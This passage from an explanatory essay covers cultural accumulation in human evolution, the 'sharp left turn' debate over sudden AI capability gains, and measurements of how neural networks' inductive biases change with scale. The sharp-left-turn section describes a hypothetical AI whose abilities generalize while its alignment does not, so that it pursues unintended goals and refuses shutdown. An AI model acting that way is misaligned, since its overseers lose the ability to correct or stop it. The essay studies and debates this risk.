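where μ is the preferred design, θ* is the best design and b is a number between 0 and 1. The value of b rises as transmission becomes more accurate. For one choice of the other quantities that gives b = 1/3, as in the experiment, cutting the variance of the copying errors to a tenth raises b to 0.73. (In this example the errors originally vary as much as the prior does.) The learners have the same bias as before, but it now has much less influence on what the population ends up with. The change is also smooth, in contrast to the growth equation.

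The task was deliberately easy, with a single peak and two sliders, and each person learned from only one predecessor. Letting people choose whom to copy might correct for bias or make the problem worse. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* gives some reason to expect that it makes the problem worse. An algorithm introduced an accurate solution that ran against people's biases, and the solution soon disappeared as people copied one another, unless they encountered it repeatedly. *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* likewise reports that appealing but inefficient solutions hold back accumulation. It adds that selective copying works best when people learn quickly and accurately how well a solution performs.

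### Whether culture builds new ways of learning

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that culture also changes how people learn, whereas the learners discussed so far kept the same abilities throughout. She calls the resulting abilities cognitive gadgets. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the dispute as being about whether imitation, language and the ability to understand other minds are products of genetic or cultural evolution. Heyes thinks children acquire them from other people, much as they learn to read.

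Reading shows that a culturally transmitted skill can become a means of learning. Nobody is born able to read, but people who have learned to read can learn many other things from books. If imitation works the same way, then culture produced a new learning process, in the sense used here, without a genetic change.

Henrich defends a related position in a commentary that Bownds (2022) quotes on the blog *MindBlog*. He argues that people are intelligent because they have culture, and that cultural selection produces new mental procedures as well as new tools. He takes the results of experiments by another group, which included Bill Thompson, to show that psychology should study how people's ways of thinking have changed over history.

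An obvious difficulty is how the process starts. A child who cannot yet imitate has to acquire imitation by some other means, so genes must supply some capacity to learn from others. Heyes's claim is more plausible if these starting capacities are simple, such as attention to other people and learning by association, which other animals also have. Experiments in which adults pass on a strategy support the claim only indirectly. They show that mental procedures can spread through a culture, but adults already have language and imitation, so the experiments don't show that infants acquire their basic procedures this way.

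Thompson, Kirby and Smith show that culture can turn a slight preference into a universal behaviour. This weakens the argument that imitation and language must be innate because they occur in every human society. It does not establish Heyes's conclusion, though, because a weak innate bias is still innate when culture amplifies it, and it might be the product of natural selection.

If Heyes is even partly right, the choice between changed learners and changed transmission is too simple. Better transmission could have spread new ways of learning, which in turn improved transmission. The growth equation can represent this feedback if λ falls or g rises as K increases. A population just below the threshold might then cross it through this feedback, without any genetic change.

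### What stone tools can date

The archaeological record is the only direct evidence of when accumulation began. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the earliest signs between roughly 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, in the late Acheulean, a tradition best known for its handaxes. Some tools from this period are so hard to make that experimenters doubt anyone could learn to make them alone or just by watching. Others combine several materials, such as a stone point fixed to a wooden shaft with adhesive. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank*, a study of the site of Jaljulia in Israel, describes handaxes made with a more elaborate method of removing flakes and interprets them as cumulative culture.

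These tools are good evidence that accumulation had happened by then, but they do not show precisely when it began. The range spans 625,000 years, or about 25,000 generations of 25 years. In the growth equation with g = 0.11, knowledge eventually doubles about every 69 generations, or around 1,700 years. An increase that took dozens of lifetimes would look instantaneous in a record this coarse. The inference also relies on modern volunteers, who may find stoneworking harder or easier to learn than people who grew up with it.

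Stone tools themselves are much older. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* uses statistical modelling to place the origin of the Oldowan, an early tradition of simple flaked tools, between 3.15 and 3.44 million years ago. Including an even earlier find moves the estimate to 3.89 million years ago. The paper acknowledges that these figures are more precise than the dates of the sites justify. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in time between dated African sites and found none long enough to suggest that people had forgotten how to make Oldowan tools.

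If Key and colleagues are right, toolmakers maintained a tradition for more than two million years before the first good evidence of accumulation. We would expect such a delay if the population was below the threshold, with losses of knowledge roughly balancing gains, but we would equally expect it if early toolmakers lacked some ability that later humans had. The absence of gaps in the record also doesn't establish a continuous chain of teachers and pupils, because a simple technique might have disappeared in one place while surviving or arising again in another.

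### Bursts without a change in the learners

Later tools seem to have changed in bursts separated by long periods of little change. Some archaeologists attribute a burst about 50,000 years ago to a change in human cognition. Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2016), in *Game-Changing Innovations*, show that a burst does not require such a change. In their simulation, people occasionally make a major invention, called a lucky leap, that makes a set of related tools possible. People also lose tools at random. When the rates of invention and loss are constant, the number of tools rises in small steps and then fluctuates around a steady level.

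Very rarely, an invention changes the rates at which a population gains and loses tools. A new way of getting food may support a larger population, or a technique such as writing may reduce forgetting. In the simplest version of the model, the steady number of tools is proportional to the square of the population and inversely proportional to the loss rate. A population that grows by half therefore ends up with 2.25 times as many tools, and halving the loss rate doubles the number. Either change produces a large burst in the number of tools, even though individuals learn exactly as they did before.

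In the same formulas, the steady number of kinds of tool depends on the rate of lucky leaps divided by the rate of loss, so doubling people's inventiveness and halving their forgetfulness lead to the same total. An archaeologist who found twice as many kinds of tool could not tell from that number whether minds or transmission had improved.

Bursts are not inevitable in the model. Kolodny and colleagues ran two simulations with identical settings and got clear steps in one and fairly gradual growth in the other, where the game-changing inventions happened to come closer together. They also warn that gradual change can look abrupt when few sites survive. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* extends the model to several populations and finds that more contact between them can also cause large bursts, as each group combines its own tools with its neighbours'.

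*A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change* (Vidiella, Carrignon and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which the tempo of cultural change depends on a bias in the learners. People notice an option with a probability proportional to its popularity raised to the power J, and then judge its quality with some accuracy. When J is 1, an option used by 10% of people gets ten times as much attention as one used by 1%. When J is 2, it gets a hundred times as much. In simulations, culture improves steadily when J is below 1 and in sudden steps when J is above 1. If J is too high, improvement stops.

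The steps occur because a new option starts out rare, and people who strongly favour popular choices overlook it unless it is much better. Vidiella and colleagues calculate how large the improvement must be:

ΔU = (J − 1) × ln(N − 1) / β

N is the number of people and β is how accurately they judge quality. With N = 1,000 and β = 0.25, a new option has to be better by 2.8 units when J is 1.1 and by 13.8 units when J is 1.5. This barrier rises smoothly from zero as J passes 1. Steady progress can therefore turn into long pauses and leaps when one bias gradually strengthens. The leaps themselves occur while the bias is constant.

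## The argument from human evolution to a sudden change in AI

Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor only a few million years ago, yet only humans build aircraft and power stations. Some AI safety researchers think this history shows that AI abilities could also rise suddenly. Others think the rise in human abilities had a cause that AI development lacks. Much of the disagreement is about whether humans changed as learners or only in what they passed on to one another.

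### The argument premise by premise

The argument has four premises:

1. Human abilities rose suddenly by the standards of evolution.
2. They rose because humans acquired a general way of thinking, which works even on problems their ancestors never faced.
3. AI training resembles evolution in the relevant respect. An automatic process keeps whatever works on a limited set of tasks, and in doing so it may produce a general way of thinking that nobody designed.
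4. The goals that such a process instils do not generalize as far as the abilities do.

If all four are true, an AI system could become capable in many new fields at once and use its abilities for goals its developers never intended.

*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) supports the claim of a sudden rise with measures such as flying speed, altitude and cargo weight, on which humans with machines far outdid every other species. However, these measures show when the machines appeared, many thousands of years after brains like ours.

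Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long used human evolution as evidence about AI. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), he considers it alongside the history of computer chips and chess programs. He proposes that each side in the debate write down a curve showing how much a given investment in intelligence returns, so that historical evidence could refute it.

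When announcing the report, Yudkowsky gave the growth of our ancestors' brains as an example. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so selection favors a larger brain only while the benefits of the extra tissue outweigh the energy it uses. Yudkowsky infers that each addition of brain tissue was becoming more valuable, presumably because better wiring made better use of it. The AI equivalent would be a design change that makes each additional parameter more useful. Yudkowsky cautions that brain growth does not directly measure how intelligence increases with brain size.

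In a written discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky argues that humans have a general way of thinking. Building a nuclear power station takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy, none of which helped our ancestors survive. Selection favoured brains that could chip handaxes and outwit rivals, and those same brains could also do science and engineering. Selection also changes only a few genes at a time. Yudkowsky concludes that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must be enough to make many fields accessible at once.

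### What the sharp left turn is

Soares used the term "sharp left turn" for the point at which AI systems start to work very well in fields far from their training. The Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* (2024) defines it as a scenario in which a system's abilities generalize across many fields while its earlier alignment does not. A system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intend.

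Soares illustrates the scenario with a fictional company that trains an AI system in games and simulations. The system learns to follow instructions in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The developers conclude that alignment is easy. Then the system's abilities start to generalize, and it is no longer willing to be shut down.

Soares compares good thinking to a well that systems slide into from many directions. Different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate reasoning, because faulty reasoning fails at all of them. A system can apply those lessons to almost any goal, so nothing comparable pulls it towards the goal its developers intended.

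This claim is about ambiguous data, like the red ball and the blue cube. "Do what the operators want" and "do what the operators reward" may both fit every training example, in which case inductive bias determines which one the system adopts. The two goals lead to different behavior only in situations that training did not cover, and a system with new abilities can create many such situations.

Humans are the argument's main example. Natural selection gave our ape ancestors an appetite for food and sex because apes with those appetites left more descendants. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they kept the appetites and invented contraception.

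Commentators disagree about how badly this went, judged by genetic fitness. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, summarizes the case made by Katja Grace and Jacob Cannell, who point out that humans have not died out and that most people still want children. Byrnes also describes an argument that goals should generalize further than abilities. People have opinions about many things they cannot do, such as making a super-plague, so an AI system could learn what people want well before it could bring it about. This argument assumes the system has adopted people's wishes as its goal, which Soares doubts.

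Soares thinks a sharp left turn does not require AI systems that rewrite their own code, since humans far surpass other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. He accepts that such rewriting, which many people associate with sudden AI progress, could also cause one.

### Christiano's reply that the target changed

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in 2018 that evolution had mostly not selected for the abilities that later made humans powerful. Ngo (2020) quotes the reply at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and calls it the "changing selection pressures" argument.

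Suppose people breed dogs for coat colour for centuries and then start choosing the fastest runners. Running speed will rise quickly at first, because the earlier breeders ignored easy gains in speed. Christiano thinks something similar happened to our ancestors. A chimpanzee's success depends little on designing tools or accumulating knowledge, so simple changes that would greatly improve these abilities may have gone unused. Passing on knowledge also benefits the group much more than the individual who does it, and selection acts mainly on individuals. Once conditions changed and selection began to favour these abilities, they improved quickly.

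AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage. Christiano therefore expects developers to find the easy gains early, so that usefulness rises fairly smoothly.

Christiano's reply is compatible with jumps in inductive bias. He expects continuity only in what developers optimize, and says that other features of a technology change rapidly all the time. Inductive bias may be one of those features, since developers mostly optimize loss, test scores and usefulness.

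Yudkowsky concedes that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim for general ability. He still considers the human case informative because it shows that small changes can have very large effects. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of the human impact on the world.

Even if such a change exists, we cannot infer when AI developers would come across it. If they find it while their systems are still weak, the first general system will be weak too. Yudkowsky calls this very plausible, but adds that the developers could then give the system a hundred times as much compute.

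Ngo doubts that developers will keep finding every simple improvement, giving this a 30% chance. AI researchers, for example, dismissed neural networks for years after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. He also suspects that nobody who had seen only chimpanzees would have predicted how much they could gain from culture.

Ngo also explains how abilities could rise steeply without a change of target. If each attempt to copy a skill succeeds with probability p, a chain of learners lasts on average for 1/(1 − p) attempts, including the one that fails. That is 10 attempts when p is 90%, 20 when it is 95% and 100 when it is 99%. Culture therefore becomes much more useful as copying gets close to perfect, even if copying improves at a steady rate. The curve is smooth, but extrapolating from its early part would badly underestimate the rest.

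Finally, Ngo points out that developers don't select abilities directly. They give an optimizer a task they can measure, such as predicting text, and hope the resulting skills carry over to the tasks they care about. Training may therefore neglect an important ability for a long time, as natural selection did. Ngo considers Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing.

### Pope's reply that culture opened a blocked channel

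Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the human rise to culture. On his account, nearly everything an animal learns in its lifetime is lost when it dies. Only genes pass to the next generation, and selection changes them very slowly. Culture let each human generation pass on part of what it had learned.

Pope estimates how much faster culture advances than genes. Suppose learning makes two small changes to a brain every second. Over a 20-year generation, that comes to about 1.2 billion changes, while natural selection makes one. If only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the shared culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

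The estimate treats a moment of learning as equal to a generation of selection, though Pope suspects that brains also gain more from each update. It depends even more on the fraction of learning that people pass to the next generation. If that fraction were one in a billion instead of one in ten thousand, culture would be hardly faster than genes. Nobody has measured it for early humans, so the calculation shows only that the start of cultural transmission could have had an enormous effect.

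In Pope's account, brains improved smoothly as they grew or became more efficient, but this mattered little until culture could accumulate. The jump in human capabilities came from this new way of passing knowledge between generations, and it required no sudden change in how any individual brain generalized.

Pope argues that AI development has no comparable barrier to passing on what is learned. To match evolution, developers would have to train millions of small models, delete what each had learned, and use the results only to slightly adjust the starting point of the next batch. Developers instead put most of their compute into one large training run and keep the result, though they use smaller runs to prepare for it. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute.

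Developers often train a new model from scratch, which seems to discard what earlier models learned. Pope replies that each leading model uses several times as much compute as the one before it. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used one ninth as much compute as the new one, so reusing it perfectly would add only 11%. Even with a factor of two, reuse would at most double the total, far less than a 100,000-fold increase.

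Pope also notes that researchers have tried training methods with an inner learner inside an outer one. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times more compute in the inner loop than in the outer one, compared with a ratio of about a billion to one in evolution. Later work got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop.

Pope thinks AI could still progress rapidly if AI systems did AI research or sought out new training data that made them more capable. He expects each to have a smaller relative effect than human culture had, because neither would suddenly make use of so much previously wasted learning.

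### Kulveit's objection that other animals had the channel too

Pope's explanation assumes that almost nothing learned passed between generations before human culture. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit considers this somewhere between speculative and wrong. Young animals imitate their parents, and parents also influence their offspring through epigenetic marks, conditions in the womb and the surroundings they leave behind, such as beaver dams. In some parts of a monkey's cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Kulveit takes this as a sign that imitation could already transmit a lot of information before human culture. If animals could already pass on that much and had so much to gain from doing so, it is odd that no other species advanced as rapidly as humans did.

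Kulveit suggests that our ancestors may have had enough capacity to transmit information but lacked something particular to transmit. In his thought experiment, repeating one exact string of 128 bits gives an ancestor a magical 50% advantage in fitness. A species could be easily able to pass the string on and get no benefit until somebody stumbled on it. Symbolic language might have been such a discovery. If so, the human rise was less predictable than Pope believes, and AI developers could stumble on something similar.

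Stone toolmaking began long before the first good evidence of cultural accumulation, which supports part of this objection. A defender of Pope could answer that imitation without language carries little general knowledge. Both views also fit the growth equation for culture if many species passed on some of what they learned but humans were the first to cross the threshold.

But this version of Pope's explanation is less reassuring about AI, because it requires showing both that AI systems can inherit what earlier ones learned and that they are already above the threshold. If they are still below it, a small improvement might carry them across.

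Kulveit also doubts that AI training wastes so little of what models learn. In 2023 a user could explain something new to GPT-4, open a new conversation and find that the model no longer had the information. What a model learns from its input is lost when the conversation ends unless someone saves it or trains a later model on it, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. How large this loss is compared with what pretraining already supplies is an open question.

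### Whether AI research would repeat the mechanism

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, argues that Pope's two routes to rapid AI progress closely resemble human culture. He compares AI systems that improve other AI systems to people working out how to teach one another, and systems that look for useful training data to people preparing lessons for their children. He does not think rapid progress requires a billionfold imbalance between inner and outer learning. If an AI system could do the work of a human researcher, many fast copies of it could speed up research by orders of magnitude.

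In a reply beneath the post, Pope calls the similarity low for AI research and moderate for the search for data. He objects to judging the risk by similarity, and would instead work out what caused each outcome and check which causes are shared. For example, more optimization produces more progress in both human history and AI development. In AI, this principle predicts that existing trends will continue, but in human evolution it predicts a sharp jump, because culture put so much unused learning to use at once.

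They also disagree about what counts as evidence, and Bayes' rule makes the disagreement precise. Let G be the hypothesis that sudden jumps are a general feature of systems that learn to learn. Observing the human jump multiplies the odds of G by

P(jump | G) / P(jump | not G)

Pope thinks that the blocked channel made a human jump almost certain whether or not G is true. If so, observing the jump hardly changes the odds of G. If instead the jump had a 10% chance without G and was certain with it, observing it would multiply the odds of G by ten, raising a prior of 20% to 71%.

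Mowshowitz argues that a history of slow, steady gains over millions of years would surely have made people less worried about a sudden change in AI, so the actual history must make them more worried. Pope answers that such a history would contradict nearly everything he believes about how optimization works. Mowshowitz accepts that the actual outcome would be no evidence if it was that predictable, but thinks most people could not have predicted it beforehand. Kulveit's objection supports Mowshowitz's view, because it is hard to be confident that humans were bound to take off if nobody knows why only they did.

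Part of the disagreement is over what "sharp left turn" means. Pope uses the phrase only for a sudden gain in generality that also breaks alignment, and he calls rapid progress that doesn't break alignment a fast takeoff. Mowshowitz uses the phrase more broadly, even for individual people who behave in new ways once they get the chance.

Pope also describes how a system could learn from its own output. A model produces many answers, a judge scores them, and the next model trains on the best ones. The cycle can continue as long as the judge's scores track real quality. In chess the rules determine who won, and in mathematics a program can check a proof. Pope expects that in most other fields the scores will drift away from real quality and improvement will stop. Mowshowitz adds that each new model would inherit and perhaps amplify the judge's flaws.

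### Byrnes on autonomous learning

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. Byrnes prefers to compare AI training with what a person learns in one lifetime. He still expects a sharp left turn, for a reason he thinks Pope's account leaves out.

Byrnes argues that open-ended progress requires generating and sharing ideas, selecting the good ones, and continuing to build on them. Pope focuses on how ideas pass from one learner to the next, but Byrnes argues that this is not enough, because a system that can absorb and repeat human knowledge still depends on people to discard bad ideas and build on good ones.

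Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. They also need no program to check their proofs, because they can tell whether an idea makes sense, and this judgement improves with practice. Byrnes calls it discernment and stresses that people can apply it in fields that have no automatic judge, such as economics, law and philosophy. He therefore answers Pope's point about unreliable judges by arguing that the judge can improve too.

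Byrnes separates this kind of progress from changes in the brain by imagining a demigod, Ev, who designs humans and leaves them alone for 100,000 years. Their brains stay essentially the same and nobody gives them a new training method, yet they go from stone tools to nuclear weapons, and many of the things they come to want would astonish Ev. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift, meaning that the learners' own discoveries keep putting them in situations their designer never tested.

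In a discussion under the review, a reader argued that AI abilities should grow gradually because small gains in accuracy require enormous increases in compute. Byrnes replied that AI systems can also improve through autonomous learning, which is separate from scaling. He also distinguished autonomous learning from AI systems doing AI research, which he compared to early humans breeding cleverer children. Our ancestors' abilities grew without such breeding.

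Byrnes judged in January 2025 that publicly available models did not yet combine all three ingredients to any significant degree. AI systems have since proved long-standing conjectures in mathematics, so they can clearly generate important new ideas and select good ones in that field, often with the help of a proof checker. A proof alone does not show that a system retains what it learns and builds on it, or that it could do so in a field with no reliable checker.

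In the later *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, Byrnes again discusses a qualitatively different next generation of AI. A comment on the interview is relevant to how such progress might accumulate. It compares training a model on the unedited output of earlier models to giving a schoolchild the lab notebooks of a million graduate students. Scientists turn such notes into papers and then into textbooks, which is the kind of selection Byrnes has in mind.

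Byrnes thinks the change is more likely to take perhaps a couple of years than to happen in a single training run. A transition that long might not count as a discontinuity.

### Where each side expects the break

Soares and Yudkowsky expect that as developers add compute or improve the design, a single learner will begin to generalize to fields far from its training, even if it inherits nothing from earlier AI systems. That would be a shift in preference or a new learning process, and measurements on smaller systems might give little warning of it. Soares admits that most of the advance evidence he expects is already available, which makes the prediction hard to test in advance. He adds that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI systems that pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp turn.

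Pope expects each learner to improve smoothly with scale. He expects any break to come from what passes between training runs, and progress would then accelerate sharply around when AI systems contribute more to AI research than people do. Mowshowitz expects the same feedback to have a much larger effect. In both cases, the inductive bias of each system could stay the same throughout.

Byrnes also expects a change inside the learner, but he expects it to appear as a system keeps working. A system of fixed size would keep improving without new data from people, so a graph of ability against parameters might not show the change.

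Experiments could help separate these predictions. If networks trained on the same human-written data showed a jump in how they generalize as their size increased, that would support Soares and Yudkowsky. A jump that occurred only when networks of a fixed size learned from their predecessors' work would suggest that inheritance was the cause.

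## Measurements of inductive bias as networks and datasets grow

Researchers have tested how networks of different sizes, and with different amounts of training, generalize from ambiguous examples of grammar, invented facts and images. The networks' preferences changed with scale, sometimes a great deal and not always in the same direction, but few of the experiments covered enough sizes to distinguish a sudden jump from a steep but continuous change.

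### Counting the examples that overturn a preference

Researchers can find out which of two rules a network tends to learn by training it on examples that fit both and testing it on examples where the rules disagree. To measure how strong this bias is, they repeat the training with a few added examples that fit only the other rule and count how many it takes to change the network's answers, much as Turney proposed.

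For their RoBERTa experiments, Warstadt and colleagues paired four grammatical features with five superficial ones to make 20 ambiguous yes-or-no tasks. They used separate, unambiguous tasks to check that each network could detect both features in a pair, because relying on one feature is evidence of a preference only if the network can also detect the other.

They summarized the answers in a linguistic bias score, the correlation between a network's answers and those the grammatical rule would give. A score of 1 means the network always follows grammar, −1 means it always follows the superficial rule, and 0 means it favours neither. If "yes" and "no" cases are equally common and the network errs equally often on both, the score is 2a − 1, where a is the share of answers that follow grammar. A network that follows grammar 75% of the time therefore scores 0.5.

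Warstadt and colleagues pretrained three networks on each of four amounts of text and added the public version of RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words. The table shows roughly how many counterexamples it took to shift each group towards generalizing by grammar.

| Words of pretraining | Counterexamples per 10,000 training examples |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 100 |
| 10 million | 30 to 100 |
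| 100 million | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion | Answers already mixed with none |

In the table, the preference for superficial rules appears to weaken gradually as the training text grows to a billion words. The preference for grammar seems to emerge suddenly after that because, without counterexamples, all the networks up to a billion words still mostly followed superficial rules. The shape of the change beyond that point is unknown, since no network was trained on between 1 billion and 30 billion words. The networks also differed in more than the amount of text, as the public version learned from a wider mix of text and some networks trained on less data were smaller.

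Warstadt and colleagues use the term "phase transition" for the switch that networks make as counterexamples are added. A learner with a fixed prior would also switch, so the evidence for a change in bias is that networks with more pretraining switched after fewer counterexamples. The preference also depended on the features involved. Most networks ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but they relied heavily on whether every word in a sentence began with a capital letter.

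### The word-overlap shortcut

In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) studied a shortcut that networks learn from ordinary training data when the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The shortcut is to rely on word overlap, so a network that uses it will conclude from "The doctors visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctors. Fewer than one in a thousand training examples contradict this shortcut.

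Bandel and colleagues measured how much more accurate networks were on sentence pairs where word overlap gives the right answer than on pairs where it gives the wrong one. A larger difference means that a network relies more on overlap. They tested the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, two related language models. The large versions have about three times as many parameters.

| Network | Passes through the data | Accuracy when overlap is right | Accuracy when overlap is wrong | Difference |
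|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 1 | 97.3% | 3.6% | 93.7 |
| BERT large | 1 | 91.1% | 27.6% | 63.5 |
| BERT base | 6 | 62.0% | 43.5% | 18.5 |
| BERT large | 6 | 82.6% | 68.0% | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa base | 1 | 99.4% | 9.7% | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa large | 1 | 99.8% | 81.4% | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa base | 6 | 98.0% | 76.8% | 21.2 |
| RoBERTa large | 6 | 99.6% | 92.4% | 7.2 |

After one pass, RoBERTa-large got 81.4% of the misleading pairs right and RoBERTa-base got 9.7%. On the standard test for the same task, the large model scored 87.8% and the base model 85.9%. A forecaster who looked only at the standard test would have missed the large change in how the network handles misleading pairs.

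After six passes, however, the base version reached 76.8%. Much of the difference between the two sizes was therefore in how soon they stopped relying on the shortcut. The effect of parameter count looks dramatic after one pass but moderate after further training. With only two sizes of each model, neither comparison can show whether the change with size was abrupt.

The difference score can also be misleading. BERT base's score improved from 93.7 to 18.5, but its accuracy over both kinds of pair was then only about 53%, when guessing would give 50%. It had stopped relying on overlap without learning much to replace it. The trend also had exceptions. On a paraphrase recognition task, RoBERTa large relied on overlap slightly more than RoBERTa base after six passes.

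Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn better from rare examples. They compared the perplexity of base and large versions, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, on sentences from outside the training data. The large versions' perplexity was 15–33% lower on improbable sentences but only 4–8% lower on probable ones. If so, the larger networks may have abandoned the shortcut because they learned more from the few counterexamples in the data. They might still have adopted the shortcut if the data had contained no counterexamples.

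### Layers, parameters and kinds of text

Mueller and Linzen, who found that depth mattered more than width, also varied model size and training text separately. Among public versions of the language model T5, the rank correlation between the number of parameters and the share of questions that began with the right auxiliary verb was 0.58. A correlation of 1 would mean that every larger model did better.

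They then pretrained their own networks, all with the same number of layers, on 5 million words of speech to children or 10 million words of Wikipedia. The table gives the share of test questions that began with the right verb.

| Parameters | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 23 million | 62% | 7% |
| 50 million | 68% | 35% |
| 75 million | 73% | 46% |
| 157 million | 61% | 45% |
| 268 million | 57% | 26% |

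On both kinds of text, the preference for the grammatical rule rises with network size and then falls. Extrapolating from the three smallest networks would have predicted the wrong direction for the largest. The steepest change is on Wikipedia, where the preference rises from 7% to 35% as the number of parameters roughly doubles. But Mueller and Linzen pretrained each network only once, so that rise might have occurred at a different size in a second run.

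The type of text had a larger effect than the size of the network. After training on 5 million words of speech addressed to children, the 75-million-parameter network chose the right verb 73% of the time. It needed 100 million words of web text to reach 67%, and with 100 million words of Wikipedia it reached only 27%. Adding the child-directed speech to the Wikipedia text did not help. A threshold given as a number of training words therefore holds only for the kind of text on which it was measured.

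### More parameters with the same data

*Latent Taxonomies* (October 2026) found that pretraining and parameters had opposite effects in one experiment. The researchers invented eight creatures with nonsense names and arranged them in a family tree, where creatures on nearby branches shared more properties. They then mixed sentences that described these properties but never mentioned the tree into the continued pretraining of two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo 2.

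One creature also had a property that the text never attributed to its closest relative. The test compared the probability the model assigned to this property for the relative with the probability it assigned to properties of more distant creatures. The score is the difference in log-probability, so a score of 2.3 would mean that the model assigned the missing property about ten times the probability. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the text, the missing property was no longer more probable, which confirms that the models were using the hidden tree.

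In one Pythia and one OLMo 2 model, each measured at many points in training, the advantage generally grew with the amount of earlier pretraining. It fell as Pythia models grew from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, most clearly between the smallest and largest models, and it was lower in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model than in the 1-billion-parameter one. No size stands out as the point where the tendency collapsed. Each result is an average over three sets of invented words.

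The researchers suggest that larger models memorize each fact so quickly that they gain little from grouping the creatures. In support of this, larger Pythia models memorized faster and generalized along the tree more slowly. The models also differed in learning rate, because each size kept the rate from its original training. The experiment doesn't show what happens when developers increase data along with parameters, as they usually do.

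Size may have helped in one experiment and hurt in the other because larger networks learn individual examples faster. This helps a network learn from the rare sentence pairs that contradict the word-overlap heuristic, but it also lets a network store facts about eight creatures one by one. If this explanation is right, the effect of adding parameters on inductive bias depends on whether the better generalization has to be learned from exceptions or from a pattern shared across examples.

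More pretraining can increase a model's reliance on shortcuts before reducing it. *CxMP* (2026) tested OLMo 2 at successive stages of pretraining on pairs of sentences that differ in grammatical construction. The model answered randomly at first, then developed shallow heuristics, and only later made more accurate judgements. Extrapolating from the early stages would have predicted increasing use of heuristics.

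Two sizes are not enough to see any of these patterns, but *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) reports "phase transitions" from a comparison of two Llama language models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. During legal reasoning, the number of dimensions needed to describe most of the variation in the model's internal states was 501 in the smaller model and 274 in the larger one. For science, the number barely changed. The two models also came from different Llama releases, so size may not be the cause.

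### Differences between random seeds

Training also depends on a random seed, which usually determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 80 networks with different seeds in each setting. They used the question task again, with ambiguous questions and other sentences that mostly favoured the main-clause rule.

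Three-layer networks typically scored around 70% on the test questions, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100% by following the main-clause rule, but some scored 0% because they always moved the first auxiliary. The extra layers made the networks more consistent but did not determine which rule they followed. A researcher who trained only one network of each depth could therefore have reported either a rise to 100% or a fall to 0%.

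Training only one network at each size can make a gradual change look like a sudden jump. Suppose the probability that a network adopts the main-clause rule is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing sizes, and that a network scores 100% if it adopts the rule and 0% if it doesn't. The probability rises evenly, but a researcher who trains one network of each size has about a 57% chance of seeing scores jump once from 0% to 100% and stay there. The jump could appear at different sizes for different researchers.

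Zhao and colleagues observed something similar when networks learned to add numbers longer than those in their training data. Across 200 seeds at each size, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average rose more smoothly. But successful networks appeared abruptly, when the depth reached three layers or the width reached two attention heads (units that each apply attention separately). They formed a separate group with high scores, without any upward drift in the results beforehand.

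This is the best evidence of a jump in these experiments, because the number of layers cannot increase by less than one. The jump resembles the removal of an exclusive bias, since networks could now learn a rule that no smaller network had learned. The jump came well before most networks learned the rule, so someone who trained only one network per size would probably have placed it too late.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) offers a possible reason why the chance of success rises smoothly. On two artificial tasks, networks with more attention heads reached a lower loss, and the researchers suggest that each head searches independently for the right pattern. If each head had a 10% chance of finding it, at least one would succeed 57% of the time with 8 heads and 81% with 16. Adding layers worsened performance on one of the tasks, so the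 benefit of depth for English grammar does not extend to every rule.

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) measured networks' accuracy on the question task every 2,000 training steps. Depending on the seed, some networks settled on one of the two rules, and others kept switching between them even though their performance on familiar kinds of sentence was stable throughout. The preference measured in a network that keeps switching depends on when training stops.

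Vision networks show the same sensitivity. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), networks learned to judge whether two objects were the same. The runs started from identical pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples. In the two setups that generalized best, most of the five runs did well on new kinds of object, but one or two did much worse.

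### Shape and texture

The best-known measurement of bias in vision uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a keyboard covered in elephant skin. The shape bias is

nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

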